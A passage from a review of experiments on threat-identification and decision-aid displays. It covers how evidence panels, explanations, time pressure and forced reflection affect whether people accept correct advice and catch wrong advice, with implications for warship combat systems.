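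Chan ran a similar experiment, with vessels, at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The 27 participants worked there but had little or no experience of identifying contacts at sea. After 45 minutes of training, they labelled vessels friendly, neutral or suspect using an aid that drew on a drone's camera, radar and ESM receiver. Each participant judged 20 vessels with each of three displays, and the aid was wrong about six of every 20.

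The simplest display showed the aid's recommendation and a colour for each of three kinds of evidence: the vessel's appearance, its movement and its radar emissions. Red meant a possible threat, green meant no threat and yellow meant no information. A second display added a written reason for each colour, and a third also added a prediction. All three displays showed some evidence, so the experiment compared brief evidence with fuller evidence, not with a score alone.

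The table is based on Chan's averages. The catch rate includes the few cases in which a participant rejected wrong advice but then chose another wrong label.

| Measure | Colours | Colours and reasons | Colours, reasons and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejection rate | 16 per cent | 6 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Catch rate | 86 per cent | 78 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Correct identifications overall | 84 per cent | 88 per cent | 93 per cent |
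| Time to accept correct advice | 25 seconds | 24 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Time to reject wrong advice and choose the right label | 26 seconds | 33 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Trust in the aid's analysis, out of 7 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

Accuracy rose by nine percentage points, entirely because participants accepted more of the correct advice. They did not catch more of the wrong advice. They also took about seven seconds longer to reject wrong advice when the display gave reasons for that advice. They reported no increase in overall workload.

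Chan also reports that participants became better at telling right advice from wrong, which seems to contradict the flat catch rate. The measure behind this claim is sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. Calculated from the average rates, sensitivity was 0.99 + 1.07, or 2.06, for the simplest display and 1.98 + 1.02, or 3.00, for the fullest. (Chan calculated sensitivity for each participant and averaged the results, which gave 1.99 and 2.66.) Only the first term of the sum grew. A designer who saw only the higher sensitivity could easily conclude that the fuller display helped people catch errors.

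The experiment can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. Each participant saw only six pieces of wrong advice per display, and the results varied widely, so each average catch rate is uncertain by about 7 to 11 points either way.

The source of the aid's errors may also explain the result. The aid was wrong when it lacked information from the ship's own radar or from vessels' AIS broadcasts, both of which were on the participant's screen. The written reasons described the information the aid had used, so they could be accurate without showing what it had missed. A line such as "AIS not used" would have shown participants where to look.

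### Showing operators how uncertain the data are

A display can also show how uncertain the sensor data is. In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*, Riveiro, Helldin and colleagues (2014) tested this with 22 experienced air traffic operators in an air-defence scenario. The operators had a few minutes to identify and prioritise targets from uncertain data. One group's display showed the accuracy of each reading by the thickness of the lines on a graph, the uncertainty in position by a translucent circle, and the quality of the track by a number from 0 to 1. The other group used the same prototype without these additions.

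Operators who saw the uncertainty needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification. They also chose "hostile" and "suspect" more often and assigned higher priorities. But they did not identify targets significantly better, as measured by correct detections, misses or false alarms. Their confidence, workload and decision time did not change significantly either.

Riveiro and colleagues suggest that experts assume the worst when safety is at stake and the data are uncertain. That can be reasonable when choosing the label "suspect", which keeps a track under watch with little downside. It is a poor reason to choose "hostile", because uncertain data are weaker evidence for either identity. The experiment had only about 11 people in each group, so it could have missed a real change in errors. It raises a concern about bias but doesn't settle whether showing uncertainty is useful.

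The form of the display matters too. A DST Group review of uncertainty displays describes a target-identification task in which people did worse with written confidence levels added to a symbol that already showed the uncertainty. The review suggests information overload as a possible cause.

### Research on automation transparency

Researchers who study human supervision of machines call this subject automation transparency, or agent transparency. Many use a model published by Chen and colleagues in 2014, with three levels of information: what the system is doing, why it is doing it, and what it predicts will happen. Chan's three displays follow these levels.

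*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five experiments on the subject. Showing the system's reasoning generally improved performance and did not seem to change response time or workload. In some experiments, however, performance fell when the display added still more information. Trust followed no clear pattern. In one experiment it rose only when the display included uncertainty, and in another it rose when the display included reasoning but not when it included uncertainty.

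One of the five is Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, in which participants directed several uncrewed vehicles using advice from an aid. According to Chan, both this experiment and Helldin's found that transparency improved decisions whether the aid was right or wrong. The flat catch rate in Chan's experiment is therefore not a general rule. But choosing a plan for a group of vehicles is unlike deciding whose aircraft is approaching, so Mercado and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about threat displays than about planning tools.

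*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviews experiments from a wider range of safety-critical work. The review found that transparency had promising effects on performance and on situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, without adding workload. The doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* describes an experiment in which 34 navigators supervised automated collision avoidance. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their workload.

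These reviews make it hard to argue that evidence displays inevitably overload people. But they combine different tasks and measures under "performance", and a gain may come mainly from people accepting more good advice, as it did in Chan's experiment. An official deciding whether to approve a threat display needs a separate measure of how often operators catch wrong advice.

### Reliance on advice that comes without evidence

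Some experiments that look close to naval identification test only how readily people follow advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft and could revise their answers after receiving advice. The researchers examined who shows automation bias (relying too much on automated advice) and who shows algorithm aversion (rejecting it too readily). People with the least experience of AI were slightly more averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most.

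Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, and they were less likely to misjudge its advice.

This is encouraging, but training may not be the cause, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The cadets all attend one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also had about two more years to become familiar with AI tools, since they took part in May 2025 and Horowitz and Kahn had released their results by June 2023.

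Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion because, they say, Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's investigation supports a different reading, that the crew made the identification themselves after misreading or overlooking the correct data in Aegis. This matters for design because training people to trust a system's verdict would not have helped the crew, who had not been given one.

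Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested whether people rely on random advice. Participants briefly saw images in a simulated drone mission and judged whether the people in them were enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its disagreement gave no reason to change a judgement. Participants still reversed their judgement in most cases when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially.

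These experiments show that people often abandon a correct judgement because a machine disagrees, which an evidence panel would have to counteract. None of them compared advice alone with advice plus evidence.

### Drone intrusion alerts with a dashboard or a chatbot

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison between showing people a verdict alone and showing it with evidence. In the study, 57 people with some experience of AI checked the same 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The detection software had classified six of the alerts wrongly. One group saw only the verdict. A second had a dashboard showing how much each input contributed to the verdict, general trends, and the changes that would have reversed it. A third could question a chatbot about the same information.

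The researchers chose alerts on which the software's confidence did not match its correctness, so participants could not use confidence to tell whether the software was right. Each participant gave a judgement before and after using the interface.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62 per cent | 74 per cent | 71 per cent |
| Agreement with the software | 74 per cent | 86 per cent | 89 per cent |
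| Wrong first judgement corrected by right advice | 35 per cent | 50 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Right first judgement kept despite wrong advice | 57 per cent | 29 per cent | 11 per cent |

Evidence improved accuracy, but it also made people more likely to give up a correct judgement when the software was wrong. A participant who accepted every verdict would have scored 70 per cent. The dashboard group did only slightly better, and the group without evidence did worse.

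Nguyen and colleagues do not give a catch rate, but their averages imply one if every final judgement either accepted or rejected the software's verdict. Let *a* be the share of correct verdicts that participants accepted and *c* the catch rate. With 14 correct verdicts out of 20:

accuracy = 0.7 × a + 0.3 × c

agreement = 0.7 × a + 0.3 × (1 − c)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives accuracy − agreement = 0.6 × c − 0.3. The catch rate is therefore about 30 per cent with the verdict alone, 30 per cent with the dashboard and 20 per cent with the chatbot. People accepted 76 per cent of correct verdicts with the verdict alone and 93 per cent with either interface. As in Chan's experiment, the dashboard raised accuracy by making people accept more correct advice, but it did not help them catch more errors.

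This catch rate can stay level while the last row of the table falls, because that row covers only alerts that participants judged correctly at first. The catch rate also counts people who changed from the wrong answer to the right one.

The test statistics for reliance may be too high. For the last row of the table, Nguyen and colleagues report a value of 38 from a test comparing the three groups, but the published averages and spreads suggest roughly 11 for 57 people. The analysis may have treated several decisions by one person as coming from different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is. A value of 11 would still be statistically significant, so the pattern probably holds. The much smaller difference in accuracy between the dashboard and the chatbot may be due to chance.

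Participants rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard, 4.10 compared with 3.90, though they caught the smallest share of wrong advice when using it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its fluent answers made the software's verdict easier to accept without inspecting the data. A navy that chose between two displays by asking sailors which they preferred could therefore pick the one with which they catch fewer errors.

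### Explanations on a ship's bridge

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this and not that?" Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built such explanations for software that steers a ship away from collisions. The software gives each possible manoeuvre a cost for collision risk, breaches of the navigation rules, and changes of speed and course. It then proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain the choice, it compares the proposal with an alternative and picks the item on which the proposal saves most:

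explanation = the item with the largest value of (cost of the alternative − cost of the proposal)

Suppose the software gives a turn to starboard a penalty of 2 for collision risk and 5 for leaving the planned course, and gives slowing down penalties of 6 and 3. The turn has the lower total, 7 against 9, so the software proposes it. The displayed explanation is that the turn takes the ship farther from the other vessel. It leaves out that slowing down would keep the ship closer to its planned course.

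The method can only name an advantage of the proposal. This keeps the explanation short, but a threat display built the same way would show supporting evidence and hide counter-evidence. A fair version would also name the item on which the alternative does best.

Jose and colleagues showed the explanations to four experienced deck officers in four simulated encounters. The officers found them useful, particularly with several ships nearby. They also indicated that the explanations added to their workload, and one paid little attention to them in a simple encounter because the plotted path was enough. In one of the encounters with several ships, three of the four officers rejected the proposed manoeuvre because they wanted to contact the other vessels and manoeuvre differently. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the explanations improved the officers'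 decisions.

The officers disagreed about when an explanation should appear, and Jose and colleagues suggest providing it on demand. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) review 100 studies of autonomous ships and propose software that estimates the operator's state and adjusts what it explains and when. On a warship, such software could remove counter-evidence from a busy operator's screen.

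Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed people about a simulated collision-avoidance assistant. About half of the 66 people who completed the survey were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents judged two traffic situations from chart images, then saw the assistant's decision with scores for the importance of rudder and speed. Most found the output easy to understand, and few said it had changed what they intended to do. Trust was about the same in the simple and crowded situations.

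The assistant was always right, so these answers can't show whether the explanations would help anyone reject bad advice. In written comments, though, respondents worried that faulty sensors or jammed satellite signals would make the assistant give wrong advice, and that junior officers would stop judging traffic for themselves.

### Why explanations help in some experiments and not in others

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) provides the best-known evidence for the pessimistic view. Participants judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw the advice with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice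 whether it was right or wrong.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that such results depend on how much effort it takes to check the AI's advice. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Some explanations marked a route through the maze, which participants could follow to see whether it hit a wall. When the maze was hard to solve unaided, explanations that were easy to check reduced overreliance, meaning that participants accepted wrong advice less often. Explanations that took more effort to understand helped less. A larger reward for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

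On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. A simple version of the rule is to check when:

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss from the error > cost of checking

An operator can check a score with less effort if the panel shows the interrogator's state beside "no IFF reply". But the expected benefit of each check falls as the software improves. It is a fifteenth as large if an aid is wrong 2 per cent of the time instead of 30 per cent. Operators may then stop checking, even though a single missed error at sea could kill hundreds of people.

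People made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. The aids in Chan's and Nguyen's experiments were wrong 30 per cent of the time, so operators may catch a smaller share of a good threat classifier's errors than participants caught in those experiments.

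In *In Search of Verifiability*, first released in 2023, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. An account of how the model reasoned does not do this by itself. A person can verify a marked route through a maze by following it, but a list of the words that influenced a judgement about a review does not show whether the judgement is right. Fok and Weld add that most tasks offer no easy way to verify an answer, whatever explanation the software gives.

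The verification argument explains the evidence better than the view that explanations are simply persuasive. Chan's participants could compare the aid's recommendation with a radar picture and AIS data that the aid had not used, and they caught roughly 80 per cent of its errors. Nguyen's participants mostly saw evidence about the software's own calculation, and they caught 20 to 30 per cent. The two groups differed in training and task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

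A crew can seldom verify a threat score within minutes, because they can't observe intent, but they can verify some of the evidence behind it in that time. An operator can check whether the interrogator works, whether another aircraft lies on the same bearing as a radar signal, or whether the track is descending. An attribution from a neural network, such as "altitude: +0.35", gives the operator nothing to check because it describes the model, not the aircraft.

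Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, also find little benefit from explanations in general. Schemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable AI in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people did better with explained advice than with no advice, but no better than with the advice alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and that explanations made no significant difference. Averages over such varied tasks may hide a benefit where checking is easy, but anyone who claims that a particular display helps needs to demonstrate it with that display.

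### Evidence without a recommendation

If people accept a recommendation too readily, a designer can remove it, as the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In his "evaluative AI", the person chooses a hypothesis and the software shows the evidence for and against it, rather than giving an answer and justifying it. The person can then examine the alternatives in the same way. The TADMUS panel for assessing tracks had a similar feature in the 1990s, though it also displayed a current assessment.

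Miller argues that a recommendation leaves people to accept or reject someone else's conclusion. They may then ignore the explanation, because they can finish the task without it. When the software offers only evidence, they have to use it. This approach also fits how experienced naval officers test one story about a contact against another.

Track A, the silent aircraft in the friendly corridor, shows what this could add. A score groups all innocent explanations together. In the earlier example, 50 in every 1,000 friendly aircraft have an electrical fault that silences both the transponder and the data link. The software can consider friendly aircraft with this fault separately from those without it. The table gives the likelihood ratio of each observation for an attacker compared with each kind of friend, assuming that the fault does not affect how a friendly pilot flies.

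| Observation | Attacker compared with a friend with the fault | Attacker compared with a friend without the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No IFF reply | 1 | 19 |
| No data-link report | 1 | 3.4 |
| Closing course | 3 | 3 |
| Speed and altitude profile | 4 | 4 |
| Friendly recovery corridor | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All five combined | 2.4 | about 150 |

The two silences are strong evidence against an ordinary friend but no evidence against a friend with the fault. If the chance that the aircraft is hostile again starts at 10 per cent, the probabilities become about 80 per cent for an attacker, 15 per cent for a friend with the fault and 5 per cent for a friend without it. An operator who sees these columns can tell that another IFF interrogation will do little to distinguish an attacker from a friend with the fault, whereas a visual check by a fighter could.

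Le and colleagues (2024) tested Miller's idea in *Towards the New XAI*. Their software calculated the weight of evidence for and against each hypothesis, the same quantity as the doublings used for Track A. They compared showing people this evidence with showing them a recommendation plus an explanation, or an explanation alone. People who saw the evidence for each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong output. However, they failed to follow the software when it was right (under-reliance) slightly more often than people who saw the recommendation.

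That trade-off could suit a decision to fire, where accepting wrong advice may kill friendly forces or civilians. It suits the search for threats less well, because a crew needs some ranking to decide which of many tracks to examine, and a ranking is already a kind of recommendation. One solution is to rank the tracks by score but hide each track's recommended identity until the operator has opened it and recorded a first judgement. This may have limited effect, since participants in Nguyen's study also judged each alert before they saw the explanations, and many still abandoned correct answers.

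Showing evidence for both sides may not be enough if the recommendation is still visible. In one of Bansal's conditions, participants who saw evidence for the AI's two most likely answers beside its advice did no better than those who saw only its confidence. Le and colleagues changed both the evidence and how people received the advice, and they did not test naval officers. Their result is a good reason to try the approach in a combat simulator, with the catch rate and the wrongful rejection rate measured separately.

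## What changes when time is short

In Chan's experiment, participants took about 33 seconds to reject wrong advice and choose the right label when the display gave reasons. A crew facing the supersonic missile in the earlier example has about 12 seconds. A display that helps an operator who has half a minute may be useless in that time, so designers also need experiments with deadlines.

Most of these experiments test novices on artificial tasks, such as finding weapons in X-rays of luggage or matching photographs of faces. To create time pressure, some limit how long people can look at the evidence, others limit how long they can take to answer, and others only show a countdown on the screen.

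### What people skip when they hurry

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured how much evidence people inspect before they decide. They asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Participants uncovered each image through a small mouse-controlled window, so the researchers could record how much of it they had seen. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time first indicated whether the bag contained a weapon.

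People searching bags for weapons were 90.4 per cent accurate with 10 seconds and 83.7 per cent accurate with 5. Most of the extra errors were missed weapons. When a bag held no weapon, the hurried group stopped after inspecting less of it. An operator looking for counter-evidence has a similar problem. They can stop once they find one piece, but to conclude that there is none they have to look everywhere, and a hurried operator doesn't have time to do that.

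Hurried participants also depended more on familiar locations. In 70 per cent of the bags that held a weapon, it was in the same quarter of the image. Participants with 5 seconds were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter, while those with 10 seconds were equally accurate wherever it was. A hurried officer may likewise look at an aircraft's origin and IFF response, the cues officers normally weigh most, and overlook an unusual cue that matters more.

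The aid's announcement shortened the search too. Participants uncovered less of the bags without weapons when they had the aid than when they worked alone. That saves time if the aid is right, but here they were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3 per cent) than without it (88.3 per cent).

Looking at less evidence does less harm if the operator picks the right items. A simple way to compare checks is:

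value per second = chance that the check exposes a wrong score ÷ seconds it takes

Suppose a two-second look at a sensor-fault warning would expose 30 per cent of wrong scores, while reading the full evidence list for 30 seconds would expose 60 per cent. That is 15 percentage points per second for the warning and only 2 for the list. An operator with 12 seconds left should look at the warning and ignore the list.

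### Whether time pressure always increases overreliance

People often claim that time pressure makes operators accept more wrong advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) provides the best support for this. Online participants played doctors who used a list of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a workable but inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. It also gave a reason that participants could easily check.

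In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some had no timers, while others saw one countdown for the whole session and another for the recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien, which they could exceed. The table gives average scores, with one point for the best medicine and half a point for a workable one. "Flawed advice" means a wrong or inferior recommendation.

| Form of help | Measure | No timers | Timers |
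|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Score | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | Time per alien | 86 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Advice shown at once | Score | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| | Time per alien | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| | Flawed advice followed | 41 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | Score | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| | Time per alien | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |
| | Flawed advice followed | 36 per cent | 44 per cent |

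When the advice appeared at once, timers significantly increased the share of flawed advice that people followed (p = 0.008). The average score fell by only 0.03, so this change was hard to see from the average alone.

Swaroop and colleagues explain this by anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust away from it. Hurried people stop adjusting sooner and end up closer to the recommendation. But following the AI more often was also a sensible way to save time, since people working alone scored only 0.51 with timers, while the AI's recommendations alone would have scored 0.70. A ship's crew can't judge its decisions by an average score, because quick decisions about many airliners don't make up for shooting one down.

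An earlier experiment by the same researchers found no significant effect of time pressure. The 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and the share of flawed advice they followed rose only from 51 per cent without timers to 56 per cent with them (p = 0.13). The alternation may have hidden a larger effect, because people who had worked against the clock kept working fast in the blocks without timers. Crews that train mainly on missile attacks could likewise rush when an approaching aircraft leaves them several minutes.

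#### Matching faces in two seconds

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) found that people relied more on an automated system under time pressure, but found no clear rise in how often they accepted its errors. The 129 online participants saw two photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and had to decide whether they showed the same person. They gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and then gave a final answer with no time limit.

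Participants changed their answers in 17.7 per cent of trials after a 2-second look and in 14.8 per cent after a 10-second look. The published averages imply that about 37 per cent of their first answers were wrong after 2 seconds and 32 per cent after 10. Because the system was nearly always right, it disagreed with them about that often. They switched in a little under half of the disagreements in both cases, so time pressure hardly made them more willing to follow the system.

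The system's wrong verdicts still misled people, whose accuracy fell 44 per cent from its initial level after a 2-second look and 31 per cent after a 10-second look. The difference was not statistically significant, but each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

Participants switched to the system's answer mostly when they were unsure of their own. When they had guessed, they switched in 30 per cent of trials in which the system was right and 33 per cent of those in which it was wrong. When they felt certain, they switched in 6.7 per cent of trials, whether the system was right or wrong. The photographs were gone, so they couldn't check the system's answer and relied on how confident they were in their own. The comparison with a ship is loose, since a radar track stays on the screen and keeps changing, but an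 operator who can't check a score may also decide whether to accept it by how confident they already feel.

#### Results that contradict the claim

In the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, the aid made about the same difference with 5 seconds as with 10, so there was no sign that hurried people depended on it more. They had little reason to depend on it, because they were slightly more accurate than the aid when they worked alone. Rieger and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments by Rice and others, in which much harsher time limits made people comply more with an aid. Those limits may have left people no choice but to rely on it.

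Giving people less time for the final decision can even reduce their reliance on the AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. People followed the suggestion more often when they had longer for the final decision, and tended to keep their first answer when they had less. The effect of study time depended on the task.

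Anchoring can explain both this result and Swaroop's. Hurried people stay close to whichever came first, the advice or their own judgement.

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) reports mixed results from a military planning task in which participants matched missiles to missions. When the researchers tightened the timing near the end, participants called on the automation significantly more often, but how they solved the problem did not change significantly. Asking for help more often does not in itself show overreliance, since the help may be good. Although the task is naval, planning a strike is a different job from deciding whose aircraft is approaching.

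Time pressure doesn't always increase overreliance. The risk seems greatest when the software is usually more accurate than a hurried person and its recommendation appears before that person has thought about the case. Both conditions are likely on a warship whose display shows a threat score as soon as the radar forms a track.

### Advice after the operator's own judgement

If an early recommendation acts as an anchor, operators could record their own judgement before the display shows the score. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, tested this order in two luggage-screening experiments. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, with a highly reliable aid, a less reliable one or none.

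In one experiment, the aid gave advice before the inspection, and time pressure harmed performance whether or not people had an aid. In the other, the advice came after the inspection, and time pressure harmed only the people without an aid. This supports asking people for their own judgement before showing them the aid's advice, but the result concerns overall performance, not whether people reject wrong advice. An aid that is equally accurate at 4.5 and 9 seconds can correct a hurried person's mistakes even if that person catches none of the aid's mistakes. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

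In the alien-doctor experiment, people with timers followed 44 per cent of flawed advice when they answered before seeing it and 59 per cent when they saw it immediately. Answering first took 14 seconds longer per case. That is 28 per cent of the 50 seconds available against the subsonic missile, more than all the time available against the supersonic one, and about 5 per cent of the four and a half minutes before the jet reaches launch range.

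The extra time didn't help everyone equally. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two groups by how often they followed flawed advice. On hard, timed questions, asking people to answer before they saw the advice raised the more reliant group's accuracy from 55 to 70 per cent. The less reliant group was about as accurate either way, and worked faster when the advice came at once. This comparison was exploratory, but people's reliance in the first half of a session predicted their reliance in the second. A navy could use simulator sessions to find out which operators need to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

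Asking for the operator's judgement before showing the score has two weaknesses. Operators may keep their first answer, as Cao and colleagues found, unless they have time to reconsider after the score appears. Agreement between the operator and the software can also mislead. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a study of pathologists' work, uses the term "false confirmation" for cases where inaccurate AI output reinforces a person's own mistake. If the operator and the software both treat a missing IFF reply as a sign of attack, their agreement adds no independent evidence, so the panel should still show the state of the interrogator when they agree.

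### Evidence displays with 12 or 25 seconds

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether a more transparent display compensates for a shorter deadline. Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting an aid's recommendation, and they had either 25 or 12 seconds. With 12 seconds, they accepted and rejected advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. More transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline.

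In an invented example that would fit this finding, people with 25 seconds might judge 80 per cent of recommendations correctly using a basic display and 85 per cent using a fuller one. With 12 seconds, the figures might be 70 and 75 per cent. The fuller display raises accuracy by 5 points at either deadline, but the shorter deadline lowers it by 10 points with either display. A navy that used the fuller display to justify the shorter deadline would lose more accuracy than it gained, going from 80 to 75 per cent.

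The 12-second limit happens to match the time available against the supersonic missile, and accepting or rejecting a recommendation resembles what an operator does with a score. But choosing between known vehicles is unlike identifying an aircraft, and an error has far less serious consequences for the participant than for an operator.

#### Why more evidence need not take longer

Many studies without strict deadlines find that showing evidence does not slow decisions. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that most experiments found no change in decision time, or faster decisions, when a display was more transparent, but that some found less accurate decisions because people became biased towards agreeing with the automation. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which a display showing the automation's components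 helped people respond faster when systems went wrong.

Evidence can save time if it replaces a search, as the word "climbing" would have done for the crew of Vincennes. But an average decision time can hide a delay in the cases that matter most. Chan's participants took seven extra seconds to reject wrong advice, and if a classifier were wrong in 2 per cent of cases, that delay would raise the average by only 0.14 seconds. Display tests should therefore time the rejection of wrong scores separately.

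Removing the recommendation, as in the evaluative AI approach, may also slow decisions. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied the recommendation and the supporting information separately in another uncrewed-vehicle task. People decided faster and more accurately with a recommendation. Without one, they seemed to examine the supporting information more closely, but that information improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

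This conflicts with the finding by Le and colleagues that people made better decisions when they saw evidence for each hypothesis and no recommendation. The tasks differ, and choosing a vehicle may require comparing several measurements that a recommendation combines. But the conflict is a good reason to keep the score on emergency displays until a timed test shows that crews can manage without it.

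#### Follow-up studies and military operators

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much information the display showed. Participants were no more accurate than with a fixed level. The first experiment had 73 undergraduates and 150 missions. Neither this study nor the face-matching study tested trained military operators, who may recognise familiar patterns quickly enough to have more time for checking, and may also have stronger expectations about where to look.

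Experiments with senior officers are possible. *The Effects of Time Pressure and Completeness of Information on Decision Making* (Ahituv, Igbaria and Sella, 1998) tested how time pressure and complete or incomplete information affected the decisions of 29 top commanders of the Israeli Air Force in 74 simulated air-defence sessions. The commanders had to allocate and divert aircraft against an attack, a task much closer to naval air defence than inspecting luggage. A similar simulation could include wrong threat scores and vary the evidence shown with them.

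### Forcing people to think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, studied displays meant to keep people from accepting advice too quickly. They call these cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. For each pictured meal, their 199 online participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

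Two ordinary displays showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three others forced some reflection:

- People had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- People answered first and could then change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

The table shows how people did at finding the right ingredient.

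| Measure | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42 per cent | 56 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49 per cent | 8 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Wrong AI suggestion accepted | Not applicable | 64 per cent | 48 per cent |

Forced reflection raised the share of wrong suggestions that people caught from 36 to 52 per cent. But half of the people who rejected a wrong suggestion then chose another wrong ingredient, and people with no AI still did much better on these meals. In a combat system, rejecting a wrong "hostile" label is useful even if the operator can't yet say what the aircraft is, because the crew can hold fire and keep checking.

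People caught more of the AI's errors with forced reflection, but their accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases they found the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with the ordinary displays and 67 per cent with forced reflection. On a ship, this could mean that operators hesitate more over real attackers.

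Buçinca and colleagues also report, on mixed evidence, that people disliked the designs that helped them most. People rated the forced-reflection displays as significantly more complex, 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also rated these displays lower for trust and for willingness to use the system often, but those differences were not statistically significant. The stronger evidence is a correlation across participants, in which people who trusted and liked a display more did worse when its advice was wrong.

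Sailors may click through a prompt they find pointless, so dislike still matters. The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, the rate of choosing the complete replacement rose from 2 to 11 per cent among those who enjoy demanding mental work, and from 3 to 6 per cent among the others. Both groups improved at finding the right ingredient.

The participants had no strict deadline, so the experiment can't show whether forced reflection works in 12 seconds. It suggests that a long wait is unnecessary, because the 30-second delay, the button and answering first did not differ significantly. Only about 44 people on average used each display, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. But a naval designer would need good evidence for the delay before making operators wait 30 seconds.

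### The time cost of each remedy

The table compares four ways to help operators catch wrong scores. The last two columns refer to the 12 seconds available against the supersonic missile and the 50 seconds available against the subsonic one.

| Remedy | Extra time | Evidence | With 12 seconds | With 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the operator's judgement first | 14 seconds in the alien task | People followed less flawed advice | Too slow | Possible if the operator skips other checks |
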